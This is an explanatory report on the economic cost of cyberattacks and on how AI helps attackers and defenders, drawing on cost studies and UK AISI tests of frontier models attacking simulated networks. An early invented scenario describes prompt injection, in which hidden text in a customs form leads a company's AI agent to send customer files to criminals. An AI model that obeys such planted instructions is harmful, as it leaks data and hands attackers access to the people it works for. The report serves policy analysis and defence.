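# AI-assisted cyberattacks and the security of AI systems as a national economic risk

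## What makes cyberattacks and insecure AI a national economic risk

A cyberattack is an attempt to enter, disrupt or steal from computer systems without their owner's permission. In most cyberattacks, one household or firm loses some money and time, but a few attacks stop production, payments or public services across a country. Artificial intelligence (AI) affects both kinds. Attackers can use it to work faster and more cheaply, and the AI systems that firms and governments install can also be attacked. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses. Nobody has a firm figure for the total damage. *Project Glasswing* (2026), from the US developer Anthropic, called the worldwide cost of cybercrime hard to estimate but put it at perhaps $500 billion a year, while a Reuters columnist in The Jakarta Post cited industry estimates in the trillions.

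### The basic terms

Suppose a dental practice keeps its records in a program rented from a software company, and anyone who logs in can see another patient's file by changing the patient number in the web address. This is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone do what its owner did not permit. It is a zero-day as long as the software company doesn't know about it and so has no fix. An exploit is code or a method that uses a vulnerability to gain access or cause damage, such as a short script that runs through the patient numbers and copies every file. A month later, the company releases a patch, an update that makes the program check who is requesting each file, but the exploit keeps working until someone at the practice installs it.

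Official definitions of "zero-day" vary a little. The US standards agency NIST, in its entry *zero day attack*, defines the term by whether the flaw was previously unknown, while the *Rarangi kupu Glossary* from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) defines it by whether a patch exists. The difference matters in practice because attackers can do a great deal with a flaw that is already known. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, use the term "N-days" for flaws that are known but not yet widely patched.

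Many attacks can begin without a software flaw. In phishing, criminals send deceptive messages to make someone click a link or give up a password. For example, an email that looks as if it came from a parcel company may ask a receptionist at a medical practice to log in. With the password, the criminals may install ransomware, malicious software that locks the appointment book and patient files until the practice pays.

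A clinic receptionist who asks a chatbot how to word a cancellation is using an AI model to answer a question. If the receptionist tells a program to move Thursday's patients to next week, and the program reads the calendar, writes to each patient and changes the bookings, it is an AI agent, a model connected to tools that carries out a task over many steps. The clinic could also download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its trained parameters (the numbers that determine its answers), and run it on its own computer. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists privacy and low cost among the advantages of open-weight models. But once a developer releases such a model, it can no longer watch how people use it, stop them from removing its safeguards, or take it back.

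### Attack, target and defence

Public discussion of "AI and cybersecurity" often conflates three questions: how much AI helps attackers, how easily attackers can hijack or break the AI systems that others rely on, and how much AI helps defenders. The answers can differ widely for the same organisation. A firm that has never bought an AI product can still lose money to an AI-written phishing message, and an attacker who uses no AI can cause losses at another firm by exploiting its badly secured AI agent.

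AI is unusually well suited to cyberattacks because they give it quick, clear feedback, according to *A Mythos moment?*, a Bank for International Settlements bulletin by Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026). Each step of an attack returns something a model can read, such as an error message or a log, that shows at once whether the step worked. Few other kinds of work provide such feedback. It also helps defenders, who can have a model probe their own systems and repair what it finds.

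AI systems become targets because of what their owners connect them to. An agent that can read mail, open files and issue payments has permissions that attackers want, and it routinely reads text from strangers. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the system reads, and the system follows them. This can work even if the code around the model has no flaws.

A single attack can involve AI as the attacker's tool, as the target and as the defence. In an invented example, a haulage company with 400 lorries gives an AI agent access to its mailbox, delivery schedule and customer files. A criminal group uses a model to write a separate, plausible email to each of several hundred hauliers, in the right language and with the right trade terms. The email to this company includes a customs form with hidden text. The agent reads the form, treats the hidden text as an instruction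 and sends the customer files to an outside address. The criminals find a password for the warehouse system in those files and use it to install ransomware. At three in the morning, a second AI system, which monitors the network for unusual activity, detects that the agent is writing to an address it has never used before and cuts off its account. By then the ransomware has locked the warehouse system but not the payment system. The company restores its data from a backup and loses two days of deliveries.

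If the criminals had written the email by hand, they would have reached fewer hauliers, but the agent would have been just as easy to mislead. If the company had not used an agent, the criminals could have tried the same trick on a clerk. AI as a tool for attackers and AI as a target therefore need separate estimates and remedies, and a single figure for "AI cyber risk" does not show which is causing the loss.

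According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models for others, first tried US frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of the time) to defend its network. It then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. A ban on Chinese models as a security hazard would have prevented the company from using that defence.

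Researchers disagree about whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. Aldasoro and colleagues argue that equal tools may still favour attackers, because a defender must protect every system all the time while an attacker needs only one way in. Carlini and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, expect defenders to benefit more eventually, though perhaps not during the transition. They cite the fuzzer, a program that feeds software random input to make it fail. People once feared that fuzzers would help attackers, but fuzzers are now a standard defensive tool. The two positions are compatible, since the first concerns the next few years and the second a later equilibrium. Even if defenders eventually benefit more, governments still have to manage the risk over the next few years.

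### When a firm's loss becomes a national one

The state has a reason to step in when a cyberattack does damage well beyond the firm that could have prevented it. If an attack causes a haulier to miss two days of deliveries, that is a matter for the haulier and perhaps its insurer. A firm deciding how much to spend on security considers its own losses, not those of its customers, suppliers or competitors. Aldasoro and colleagues similarly argue that firms are likely to do too little to find and report flaws in shared software, because this work may benefit the whole system more than the firm that does it.

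The simplest way for a loss to become national is for many firms to suffer at once. This happens when they rely on the same software, cloud service, AI provider or supplier. If 300 hauliers had bought the same agent and the same hidden text had misled it, supermarkets would have run short. The damage can also start at one large firm and spread through its supply chain. In 2025, a cyberattack forced a long shutdown of car production in the UK, at an estimated cost of £1.9 billion spread over thousands of organisations. *Annual Meeting on Cybersecurity 2026*, a World Economic Forum article (Suwansukroj, 2026), notes that the attack was among the reasons given for weaker GDP growth. The estimated cost was less than 0.1% of annual UK output, which is roughly £3 trillion. It was still a national event, because most of those organisations had no say in the security of the company that was attacked.

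A cyberattack may also stop an essential service, and governments build their emergency scales around this case. The UK's top category, reproduced in WiredGov's *Categorising UK cyber incidents*, covers sustained disruption of essential services or harm to national security that leads to severe economic or social consequences or to loss of life. New Zealand's requires severe disruption of a core service, or an effect on key sensitive data, that undermines economic or democratic stability. That bar is high enough that NCSC New Zealand placed both the 2020 attack on the country's stock exchange and the 2021 ransomware attack on the Waikato health board one level below it. In a more recent British example, some of the Department for Work and Pensions' online services were down for days after what Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* calls an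 AI-powered hack.

Small losses may add up to a large one. According to Suwansukroj, online fraud and scams are among the most widespread and least reported forms of cybercrime. Emergency scales grade one incident at a time, so they are of little help in measuring the total. A hundred thousand thefts of £1,000 each would count as a hundred thousand minor incidents, though together they would cost £100 million.

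Finally, cyberattacks and insecure AI can harm the economy by discouraging people from using technology. If patients refuse to let hospitals use an AI system after a leak, or small firms go back to paper invoices, the economy loses whatever the technology would have saved. Victims do not report this loss, and insurers do not cover it. It can exceed the original damage, especially where the public abandons safe systems along with the unsafe one.

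These routes differ in how often they cause a loss and how large the loss is, which affects what a government should do. Expected loss is each possible event's probability multiplied by its damage, added up across all events. Two invented risks can illustrate the difference, each with an expected loss of £200 million a year. In the first, fraudsters carry out 200,000 thefts a year at £1,000 each. In the second, an attack that halts the country's payments has a one in a hundred chance of happening in any year and would cost £20 billion. A finance ministry can plan for the thefts because next year's losses will be much like this year's. The payments failure is a tail event, a rare event whose damage far exceeds that of a normal year. It has only about a 10 percent chance of happening at least once in a decade, so most decades pass without any loss from it, but a single failure causes a hundred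 times the expected annual loss. Spare capacity, tested backups and access to emergency cash would help with such a failure, while extra fraud staff would not.

AI can increase both frequent small losses and rare large ones. It can make phishing cheaper, which leads to more small thefts. A model that finds a flaw in a program every bank uses makes a rare, large loss more likely or even larger. An analyst who tracks only the yearly number of incidents would see the rise in small thefts but could miss the greater risk of a large loss.

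### Why the question became urgent in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model that it did not plan to release to the public. The company reported that the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic gave access to eleven partner organisations, including Microsoft, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software, so that they could fix their systems first. It warned that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe once such abilities spread.

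Three details in the technical account by Carlini and colleagues explain why people outside computer security paid attention. Anthropic's model gained its hacking ability as a by-product of general improvements in coding and reasoning, which every leading developer is pursuing. Engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working exploit by morning. Over 99 percent of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched. Flaws could now be found quickly, but repairs still depended on people, many of them maintainers of free software.

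Some observers thought the alarm was exaggerated. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, separately assesses two skills that the announcement presented together. The group found a clear jump in the model's ability to write exploits, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. It could not tell how much of the model's success in finding vulnerabilities was due to money, since Anthropic had provided up to $100 million of free usage for the search. The search found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited piece of free software. Even so, Epoch AI concluded that wide availability of these capabilities would force everyone to patch much faster.

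Restricting access to Mythos Preview delayed the spread of similar capabilities by less than the announcement might have suggested. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed within weeks and did about as well in UK government tests, as Aldasoro and colleagues report. Epoch AI, however, found GPT-5.5 close to an early version of Mythos Preview but clearly weaker at exploits than the version that Anthropic's partners received. In April Mythos Preview had been the first model to take over a simulated company network from start to finish, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In July Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, did the same in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no one defending it, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test, still placed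 Kimi K3 well below the leading models. But Moonshot then published the weights, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms, and they can no longer be recalled. In August Z.ai held back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks because of its hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

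AISI estimated in the summer of 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models in cyber ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Anyone with enough computing power may therefore be able to do in about half a year what only a few vetted companies can do today. Governments have about that long to prepare, which is less than an annual budget cycle.

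AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that two OpenAI models broke into a hardened simulated network that had no planted way in. The developers' safeguards were off and no security team was responding. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, but he thought it perhaps likely that the newest models could compromise some British company networks unaided. He expects open models of similar ability during 2027. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) relays the resulting advice to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

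Analysts repeating this work for a whole economy need to take the questions in order, because each estimate depends on the one before. They start with the baseline loss, the yearly cost of cyberattacks and cyber fraud before any added effect of AI. Without it, they cannot convert a claim that AI raises losses by a fifth into pounds or dollars. They then estimate the uplift, the increase in attacks, success rate or damage that AI causes compared with the same attackers without it. Next, they trace how damage spreads through common dependencies to find where a failure could impair a whole sector, and so which AI systems most need securing and where defensive AI would do most good. A government needs these results before it can argue sensibly about who should get the best tools and who should pay for the losses, or tell the public how far its trust in a given AI system is justified.

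## Measuring what cyberattacks cost before AI is counted

The size of the baseline loss depends heavily on what the analyst counts. In an invented example, ransomware disables the tills and ordering system of a chain of thirty bakeries. The chain pays the criminals £40,000 and spends another £60,000 on consultants and replacement software. Its shops close for four days, losing £150,000 that would have covered wages, rent and profit. An analyst could correctly put the cost of the attack at £40,000 by counting only the ransom, £100,000 by adding the consultants and software, or £250,000 by also including the lost income. None of these figures includes the £25,000 a year that the chain spends on security whether or not it is attacked.

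### Four kinds of cost

*Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) sorts the costs of cybercrime into four categories. Direct losses are the money criminals take from victims through theft, fraud or ransom. Response costs are what victims spend afterwards on investigation, repairs, new equipment, lawyers and fines. Defence spending pays for prevention. Indirect costs cover everything else, including interrupted business, lost customers, stolen designs, and sales lost because people have stopped trusting online services.

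The UK Home Office instead divides these costs into those incurred in anticipation of an attack, in response to it and as a consequence of it. According to KPMG's *Economic modelling of sector specific costings of cyber attacks* (2025), the last group includes ransoms and the cost of recovery time. The bakery's £40,000 and £150,000 would therefore fall under one heading in the Home Office scheme and two in the other, so an analyst can't compare the two schemes' figures category by category.

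### Why a loss is not a fall in GDP

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of what a country produces in a given period. The ransom does not change GDP because it only transfers £40,000 from the bakery to the criminals. If the criminals live abroad, the country is £40,000 poorer, but GDP does not measure this loss. The four days without baking do reduce GDP, by up to £150,000, but by less if customers buy their bread from another shop or the chain makes up the orders later.

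Spending on security can raise GDP. When a bakery hires security consultants, their fee adds to the consulting firm's output, but statisticians deduct it again as one of the bakery's running costs. Security software that the bakery will use for years counts as investment and adds to GDP, as does security that a household or a ministry buys. A country could spend more on security every year and report higher GDP as a result, even though its engineers might otherwise have been making something people wanted for its own sake. Expressing cyber losses as a share of GDP gives a sense of their scale but does not measure how much growth the country has lost.

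### The GovAI baseline

Lukosiute and her co-authors at GovAI, a non-profit research organisation, reviewed 27 estimates of cybercrime costs, which ranged from tens of billions of dollars a year to tens of trillions. Only seven were worldwide figures that the original sources had published. The team calculated the other 20 from surveys, complaints to the authorities, cryptocurrency payments and scammers' reported earnings. They built their own total from the three sources they trusted most. It covers online fraud as well as hacking, partly because fraudsters often use personal data that hackers have stolen from firms.

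For businesses, they started with the UK government's 2025 Cyber Security Breaches Survey, a random sample of 2,180 firms. About 43 percent had noticed a breach or attack in the past year, and 16 percent of those had suffered harm, with the worst incident costing an average of £8,260. Multiplying these three numbers gives £568, or about $726, per firm, averaged across all firms in the country. They tripled this to allow for the year's other incidents, then multiplied by 1.4 million firms with employees, by 1.8 to include the public sector, and by about 32 to scale from the British economy to the world's. The result is roughly $180 billion, which they report as about $200 billion.

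The paper acknowledges that the tripling is a judgement, and the world total depends heavily on it. Firms that noticed any attacks had about twenty a year on average. The same arithmetic gives a world total of about $60 billion if only each firm's worst attack cost anything, and $1.2 trillion if all twenty cost as much as the worst.

Lukosiute and colleagues based their estimate for individuals on a 2020 survey in which Breen, Herley and Redmiles asked roughly 10,000 American adults about six kinds of online crime. The average loss was $49 per adult per year. Lukosiute and colleagues adjusted that for inflation, divided it by 30 percent because the six crimes made up about that share of reported cases, and multiplied it by 267 million American adults. They then multiplied by 3.8, the ratio of world GDP to American GDP, to get a world total of a little over $200 billion. About $38 of the original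 $49 comes from bank and card fraud, which roughly one respondent in a hundred had suffered, so the world total depends heavily on the losses that about a hundred Americans remembered.

The study's 30 percent divisor is also doubtful, because its own list of inputs gives the six crimes' share as 14 percent in 2024. Cryptocurrency and investment fraud, which the survey did not cover, have grown a lot since 2020. Dividing by 14 percent would raise the estimated loss to individuals to about $440 billion.

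Defence spending is the simplest part to estimate. Three market research firms put worldwide spending on cybersecurity in 2024 at $155 billion, $193 billion and $244 billion, and the authors took $200 billion as a midpoint. Some of that paid for cleaning up after attacks, which the business figure already includes. The authors did not know how much, so they assumed half and counted only the remaining $100 billion.

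The three parts add up to about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. An outline near the start of the study gives a narrower range of $200 billion to $550 billion. The wider interval is the one to use because it accompanies the final estimate, and because the correction to 14 percent alone would raise the total to about $740 billion, far above the narrower range.

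Scaling by GDP assumes that a country with 2 percent of the world's output suffers 2 percent of its losses, although countries differ in how much of their commerce is online, how well they defend it and who wants to attack them. The security company Kaspersky, which the study cites, finds less ransomware in Russia and its neighbours than elsewhere, probably because many of the gangs operate from there. The assumption does most harm when someone uses it to estimate one country's loss from the global total. If a ministry in Kenya or Vietnam takes its country's GDP share of the $500 billion as the national loss, it in effect assumes that its citizens and firms are attacked as often, and lose as much relative to income, as those of Britain and the United States.

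Complaints to the FBI offer a rough check, though they support only the order of magnitude. Victims reported losses of $16.6 billion in 2024. If losses again follow GDP, direct losses worldwide would be about $630 billion if one crime in ten reaches the FBI, and $70 billion if nine in ten do.

### Where the trillions come from

One often-repeated estimate of the global cost of cyberattacks, $9.5 trillion for 2024, comes from the security company eSentire. That would be about 9 percent of world output, or nearly $1,200 per person. Lukosiute and colleagues list it among the estimates with no published method.

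The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published the methods behind its 2018 study, which used three models to estimate total costs of $799 billion, $10.1 trillion and $22.5 trillion. The first two models add up what attackers could destroy or steal in each sector, then add the knock-on effects in other sectors. Neither includes the probability that an attack happens. The first takes the share of assets at risk from a study of about 50 Dutch companies. The second treats every asset as exposed, which RAND noted would include a cornfield. The third uses a database of about 900 incidents, which were recorded because they were unusually bad. It calculates the share of revenue each victim lost and applies those shares to whole sectors, as if every firm had been a victim.

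RAND's larger figures are closer to the most that could be lost. RAND was not trying to measure the annual cost of cybercrime, so people who quote these figures as annual losses are mistaken. The GovAI total omits indirect costs, and including them could bring it to $1 trillion or even somewhat more. To reach $9.5 trillion, though, indirect costs would have to be about 18 times all the other costs combined.

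### What the attack on Jaguar Land Rover cost

Omitting indirect costs matters most for large incidents. The GovAI total excludes business interruption, apart from some idle staff time counted in the British survey. Interruption made up nearly all the damage from the 2025 attack on the British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR), which shut down its computer systems after an intrusion in late August and stopped production for about five weeks from 1 September.

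The estimate of £1.9 billion comes from the Cyber Monitoring Centre, an independent British body that grades cyber events on a five-point scale. Leiserson (2025), in *A Category Three Cyber Hurricane*, compares the scale to those for natural disasters and wants other countries to adopt the same approach, because it gives governments an assessment soon after an attack. An assessment made that quickly has to rely on modelling. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss*, the centre adds up six measures, including interrupted business at the victim and its suppliers, incident response, and rebuilding computer systems.

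CIR Magazine's *JLR cyber attack may cost UK economy £1.9bn* gives the main assumptions behind the Cyber Monitoring Centre's estimate, which ranged from £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion and used data up to mid-October. JLR lost about £108 million a week in fixed costs and profit while production was stopped, or £540 million over five weeks. Rebuilding its systems would cost between £50 million and £150 million. The rest of the total must come mainly from the slow restart and from losses at suppliers, dealers and local businesses. The centre left out any ransom or data breach because it had no public evidence that either had mattered.

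Under the GovAI definitions, the £50 million to £150 million for rebuilding would count but the lost production would not, so the baseline would omit more than nine-tenths of the cost of the most expensive cyberattack in British history. JLR's own share would also be missing from insurance data, because the company had not finished arranging cyber cover when the attack came.

The centre's figure may be somewhat high. According to BBC's *JLR hack is costliest cyber attack in UK history, say analysts*, the centre did not expect full recovery until January 2026, but evo's *Jaguar Land Rover losses continue post cyber attack* reports that production was back to normal by mid-November. The magazine also puts JLR's own recorded cost of the attack at nearly £260 million. This differs from the loss to the whole economy, though RUSI's *Rebooting the UK's Cyber Strategy* gives that £1.9 billion loss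 as the cost to the company. The gap between the two figures also bears on the trillion-dollar claims, because even in this extreme case the economy lost only about seven times what JLR recorded.

The stoppage showed up immediately in official statistics. ONS, the UK's statistics office, reported that vehicle manufacturing fell by 28.6 percent in September 2025, which took 0.17 percentage points off that month's GDP. GDP fell by 0.1 percent, so it would probably have risen slightly without the drop in vehicles. GDP still grew by 0.1 percent over the third quarter as a whole. In the three months to November, vehicle output was 18.9 percent lower than in the previous three months, which ONS calculated took 0.11 percentage points off GDP.

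Annual GDP is roughly £3 trillion, so the September effect was worth about £425 million and the effect over three months about £800 million. Both are well below the Cyber Monitoring Centre's total of £1.9 billion, but the figures measure different things. The ONS figures cover all vehicle makers, including any whose output fell for other reasons, but exclude dealers, cafés near the factories and suppliers in other industries. The Centre's total includes rebuilding costs, which need not reduce GDP. The output statistics are still a useful check because they are based on what factories produced.

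### The official British estimate

The newest official estimate for the UK dates from November 2025, when the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published five commissioned studies. DSIT's *Independent research on the economic impact of cyber attacks on the UK* (2025) estimates that significant attacks cost businesses £14.7 billion a year, or 0.5 percent of GDP. A minister repeated that figure in an answer in January 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

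To produce the figure, KPMG took the frequency of attacks from the 2024 edition of the government's breaches survey, counting only firms that had suffered both harm and a cost of more than £500. These were 3.1 percent of all firms, or 84,708. KPMG took the costs from publicly reported incidents, most of them American, in a dataset compiled by the research company Cyentia. It did not use the survey's own costs because it judged that many firms do not track what an attack costs them and that a sample will probably miss the few worst cases.

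The GovAI study relies on the 2025 edition of the same survey for both frequency and cost. The two can be compared if the GovAI method is applied only to British businesses, leaving out its later steps for the public sector and the rest of the world.

| | Lukosiute and colleagues, UK businesses only | KPMG |
|---|---|---|
| Firms covered | 1.4 million with employees | 2.7 million |
| Firms harmed in a year | about 98,000 | about 85,000 |
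| Yearly cost per harmed firm | about £25,000 | about £173,000 |
| Total | about £2.4 billion | £14.7 billion |

The two estimates nearly agree on the number of victims. Almost all of the sixfold gap between them comes from the loss per victim, and neither figure for that is convincing. The survey probably understates costs at the largest businesses. Fewer than 80 large businesses supplied cost data, so the average could change depending on whether a giant employer was among them. The £1.9 billion lost through the JLR attack alone is close to the £2.4 billion that the survey method gives for all businesses in the country combined.

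KPMG's cost estimates look too high for the smallest firms. Firms with fewer than ten employees account for almost three-quarters of its total, at an average of about £153,000 each. The smallest firms in the cost data have a turnover of up to £650,000, so that average would be at least 23 percent of a year's sales. It is hard to believe that 70,000 small firms a year face losses on that scale. The estimates may be too high because incidents that become public are seldom typical.

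KPMG averages losses using geometric means, which give less weight to extreme values and so pull its total down. Suppose three firms lose £1,000, £1,000 and £1 million. The geometric mean, which is the cube root of the product of the three losses, is £10,000. This describes an ordinary victim better than the arithmetic mean of £334,000 does, but multiplying it by three gives a total of only £30,000, when the firms lost just over £1 million. An analyst who wants a national total needs the arithmetic mean, because rare, enormous losses are part of that total. In manufacturing, KPMG's geometric mean is about £330,000, while one attack in twenty costs £76 million or more. KPMG calls its results indicative only. Its two main biases work in opposite directions, so nobody can tell from the published figures whether £14.7 billion is too high or too low.

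The other commissioned studies cover losses that the headline figure largely leaves out. According to DSIT's *Summary of research on the economic impact of cyber attacks* (2025), attempts to steal designs and other business knowledge cost the UK between £1 billion and £8.5 billion in 2024, and fraud that follows data breaches costs about £755 million a year. DSIT warns against adding the results together because the methods differ.

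### Which figure to use

The GovAI estimate of $500 billion is the best available figure for the yearly worldwide cost of cybercrime, as long as it is quoted with its interval and readers know that it mostly leaves out business interruption. Applying KPMG's figure of 0.5 percent of GDP to the world economy also gives a little over $500 billion. The match is partly luck, since KPMG leaves out household losses and spending on cyber defence, but it is another reason to distrust the multi-trillion figures as annual losses.

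A British official who needs the yearly cost to businesses should quote £14.7 billion as the official estimate and show the £2.4 billion figure beside it. Other governments would do better to commission their own survey than to use either number. That survey should ask for the total cost of all incidents in the year, not only the worst one, and should sample the largest employers heavily, because gaps in these two areas cause many of the problems in the British data.

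An estimate like the Cyber Monitoring Centre's suits a single large attack because it includes suppliers' losses and lost production. Output statistics are a better source for a central bank that wants to know the effect on growth.

None of these figures is enough for a budget that has to withstand a rare disaster. Annual surveys record what happened in an ordinary year, so the expected loss from rare disasters has to be estimated from scenarios. In 2022 the Office for Budget Responsibility, the UK's fiscal watchdog, estimated that an attack on critical national infrastructure could temporarily add about £30 billion (1.1 percent of GDP) to government borrowing, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Cybercrime*. This estimate measures borrowing, so it cannot simply be added to the losses of firms and households.

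Totals like these are too imprecise to show whether AI is already increasing the cost of cyberattacks. A 20% increase would add $100 billion to the GovAI figure, which is still well within its margin of error. Evidence that AI is helping attackers has to come from what they can do with it and from the incidents themselves.

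## Judging how much AI helps attackers

Nobody can directly measure how much AI helps attackers, because nobody can observe what the same attackers would have achieved without it. Analysts instead break an attack into stages, assess which ones AI makes cheaper, faster or easier, and check their assessments against controlled tests.

### What AI changes at each stage

An attack usually starts with research. A criminal group that wants to extort money from a chain of garden centres has to learn who works in its accounts office, which software it runs and which of its machines can be reached from the internet. This takes a person several hours per target but little skill. A model can do it for hundreds of companies in the same time, so AI mainly increases the number of companies a group can target at this stage.

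The group then has to get in, by deceiving an employee, buying a stolen password or exploiting a software flaw. Writing an exploit used to take rare expertise. The European Systemic Risk Board watches for threats to the EU's financial system. Its *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) lists technical work that attackers can now hand to a model, including writing exploits, adapting them to a particular institution and combining several minor flaws into one serious route in. Many more people can therefore credibly threaten a bank.

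Once inside, the attackers look for passwords that give them more access and for more important machines. Speed matters most at this stage because the defenders may notice them at any moment. A model processes each error message, tries something else within seconds and runs through the night.

AI probably has the least effect on the last stage, turning access into money. The group has to work out which files the garden centres can't do without, negotiate a ransom and get the proceeds past banks and police. A model can sort the files and draft the messages, but the group still needs a trusted accomplice with a bank account.

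Some evidence on what attackers use AI for comes from 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. *When machines attack* (Crisanto, Currat and Yong, 2026) reports that the account holders used AI at every stage of an attack, most often to weaken security controls and avoid detection, and next most often to prepare tools and infrastructure. They used it less often inside a victim's network, but that use was growing. The sample includes only the customers that one company caught.

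The UK's NCSC, in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), expects AI to raise the speed, scale and efficiency of attacks without changing what attackers want. Its account of the AI-assisted attacks that British organisations reported from September 2026 fits that forecast. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, the attackers exploited known weaknesses, but did so faster, more persistently and at lower cost.

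When AI saves attackers labour, it mostly leads to more attacks, but when it makes them more skilled, it can lead to more damaging ones. Suppose a group hits 40 firms a year and does £50,000 of damage to each, or £2 million in total. If AI lets it hit 120 similar firms, the damage rises to £6 million. If it still hits only 40, but one of them is now a well-defended software supplier whose failure costs £20 million, the damage rises to about £22 million. Evidence that AI writes good phishing emails supports a forecast of more attacks, but a forecast of more damaging attacks needs evidence that AI can defeat strong defences.

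### When a small firm becomes worth attacking

A criminal who wants money has reason to attack when the chance of success times the payoff exceeds the cost of trying:

p × V > c

Here p is the chance of success, V is what the criminal would collect and c is the cost of one attempt. Suppose a plumbing firm could pay a ransom of £10,000 and an attack has a 2 percent chance of succeeding. An attempt then brings in £200 on average. If it takes a skilled person two days, at a cost of £600, the criminal would lose £400 on average and so won't attack the firm. If AI cuts the cost to £50, the criminal would gain £150 on average.

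If a manufacturer could pay £2 million and an attack has a 1 percent chance of success, an attempt is worth £20,000 on average, so it is profitable at either price. Cheaper attacks therefore hardly affect whether criminals try the manufacturer, but they do determine whether criminals try the plumber. The smallest payoff worth pursuing is the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success, or c/p. For targets as hard to enter as the plumber, that minimum falls from £30,000 to £2,500.

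Labour also limits how many attacks a group can make, and the formula leaves this out. Two skilled people who need two days per attempt can make about 200 attempts a year, and they will target manufacturers even if attacking plumbers would also make a small profit. With AI doing most of the work, the same two people could also attack 10,000 plumbers. About 200 of those attacks would succeed and bring in £2 million, for a profit of £1.5 million.

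The victims would lose far more than that. In the earlier bakery example, the ransom was £40,000 of the £250,000 total loss. At the same ratio, the plumbers would lose £12.5 million. An attack that earns a criminal very little can therefore still be expensive for the economy.

The condition applies only to attackers who want money. Aldasoro and colleagues point out that states pursue espionage, disruption or strategic advantage, and that some individuals act for notoriety or ideology. Lower costs let these attackers do more with a fixed budget, but they do not choose targets based on a ransom.

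### Phishing and impersonation

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested how well AI deceives people by email. The researchers divided 101 participants into four groups and counted how many clicked a link. Of those sent generic phishing emails, 12 percent clicked. The rate was 54 percent for emails that human experts had tailored to each recipient, and the same for emails from an AI system that had researched the recipients by itself. When a person checked and corrected the AI's work, it was 56 percent.

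How much AI helps criminals depends on what they would otherwise have sent. AI-written emails get four and a half times as many clicks as generic ones, but no more than emails written by an expert, where AI only saves labour. The comparison with generic emails fits most mass fraud better, because few gangs can research every recipient by hand. However, each group had only about 25 people, so the click rates could easily be off by 20 percentage points. A bank or a second password check may also still prevent a theft after someone clicks.

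Voices are easy to fake convincingly. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) found that listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real person's about 80 percent of the time. They recognised a voice as AI-generated only about 60 percent of the time, not much better than guessing. An accounts clerk who gets a call from the boss has less reason to be suspicious than someone in an experiment, but can check by hanging up and calling the boss back.

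Faked video can deceive people too. In 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup sent fraudsters about $25 million after a video call with faked versions of colleagues. A single case shows that the method can work but not how often criminals use it, so analysts cannot estimate national losses from it.

### What the British tests measure

AISI tests technical skill in two ways. The first is a set of 95 narrow tasks at four difficulty levels. In each task, the model must find and exploit a planted weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the tasks cover skills such as breaking weak encryption, attacking websites and working out how a program functions without its source code. Expert-level tasks typically require ten or more years of human experience.

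In spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview solved 68.6 percent of the expert tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 71.4 percent. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had released shortly before, solved 52.4 percent. Both leading models scored well above GPT-5.4, but the 2.8-point gap between them is too small to rank them. AISI had first reported 73 percent for Mythos Preview, so that model's published score changed by more than the gap.

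A real intruder has to combine many skills that narrow tasks test one at a time. AISI therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts.

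Within weeks, a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. It also completed three of ten attempts on a simulated power plant that no model had solved before. AISI tracks this progress by the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they take humans. In February 2026, AISI estimated that task length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or grown nearly sixfold per year. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling every eight months, or less than threefold growth per year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded both trends.

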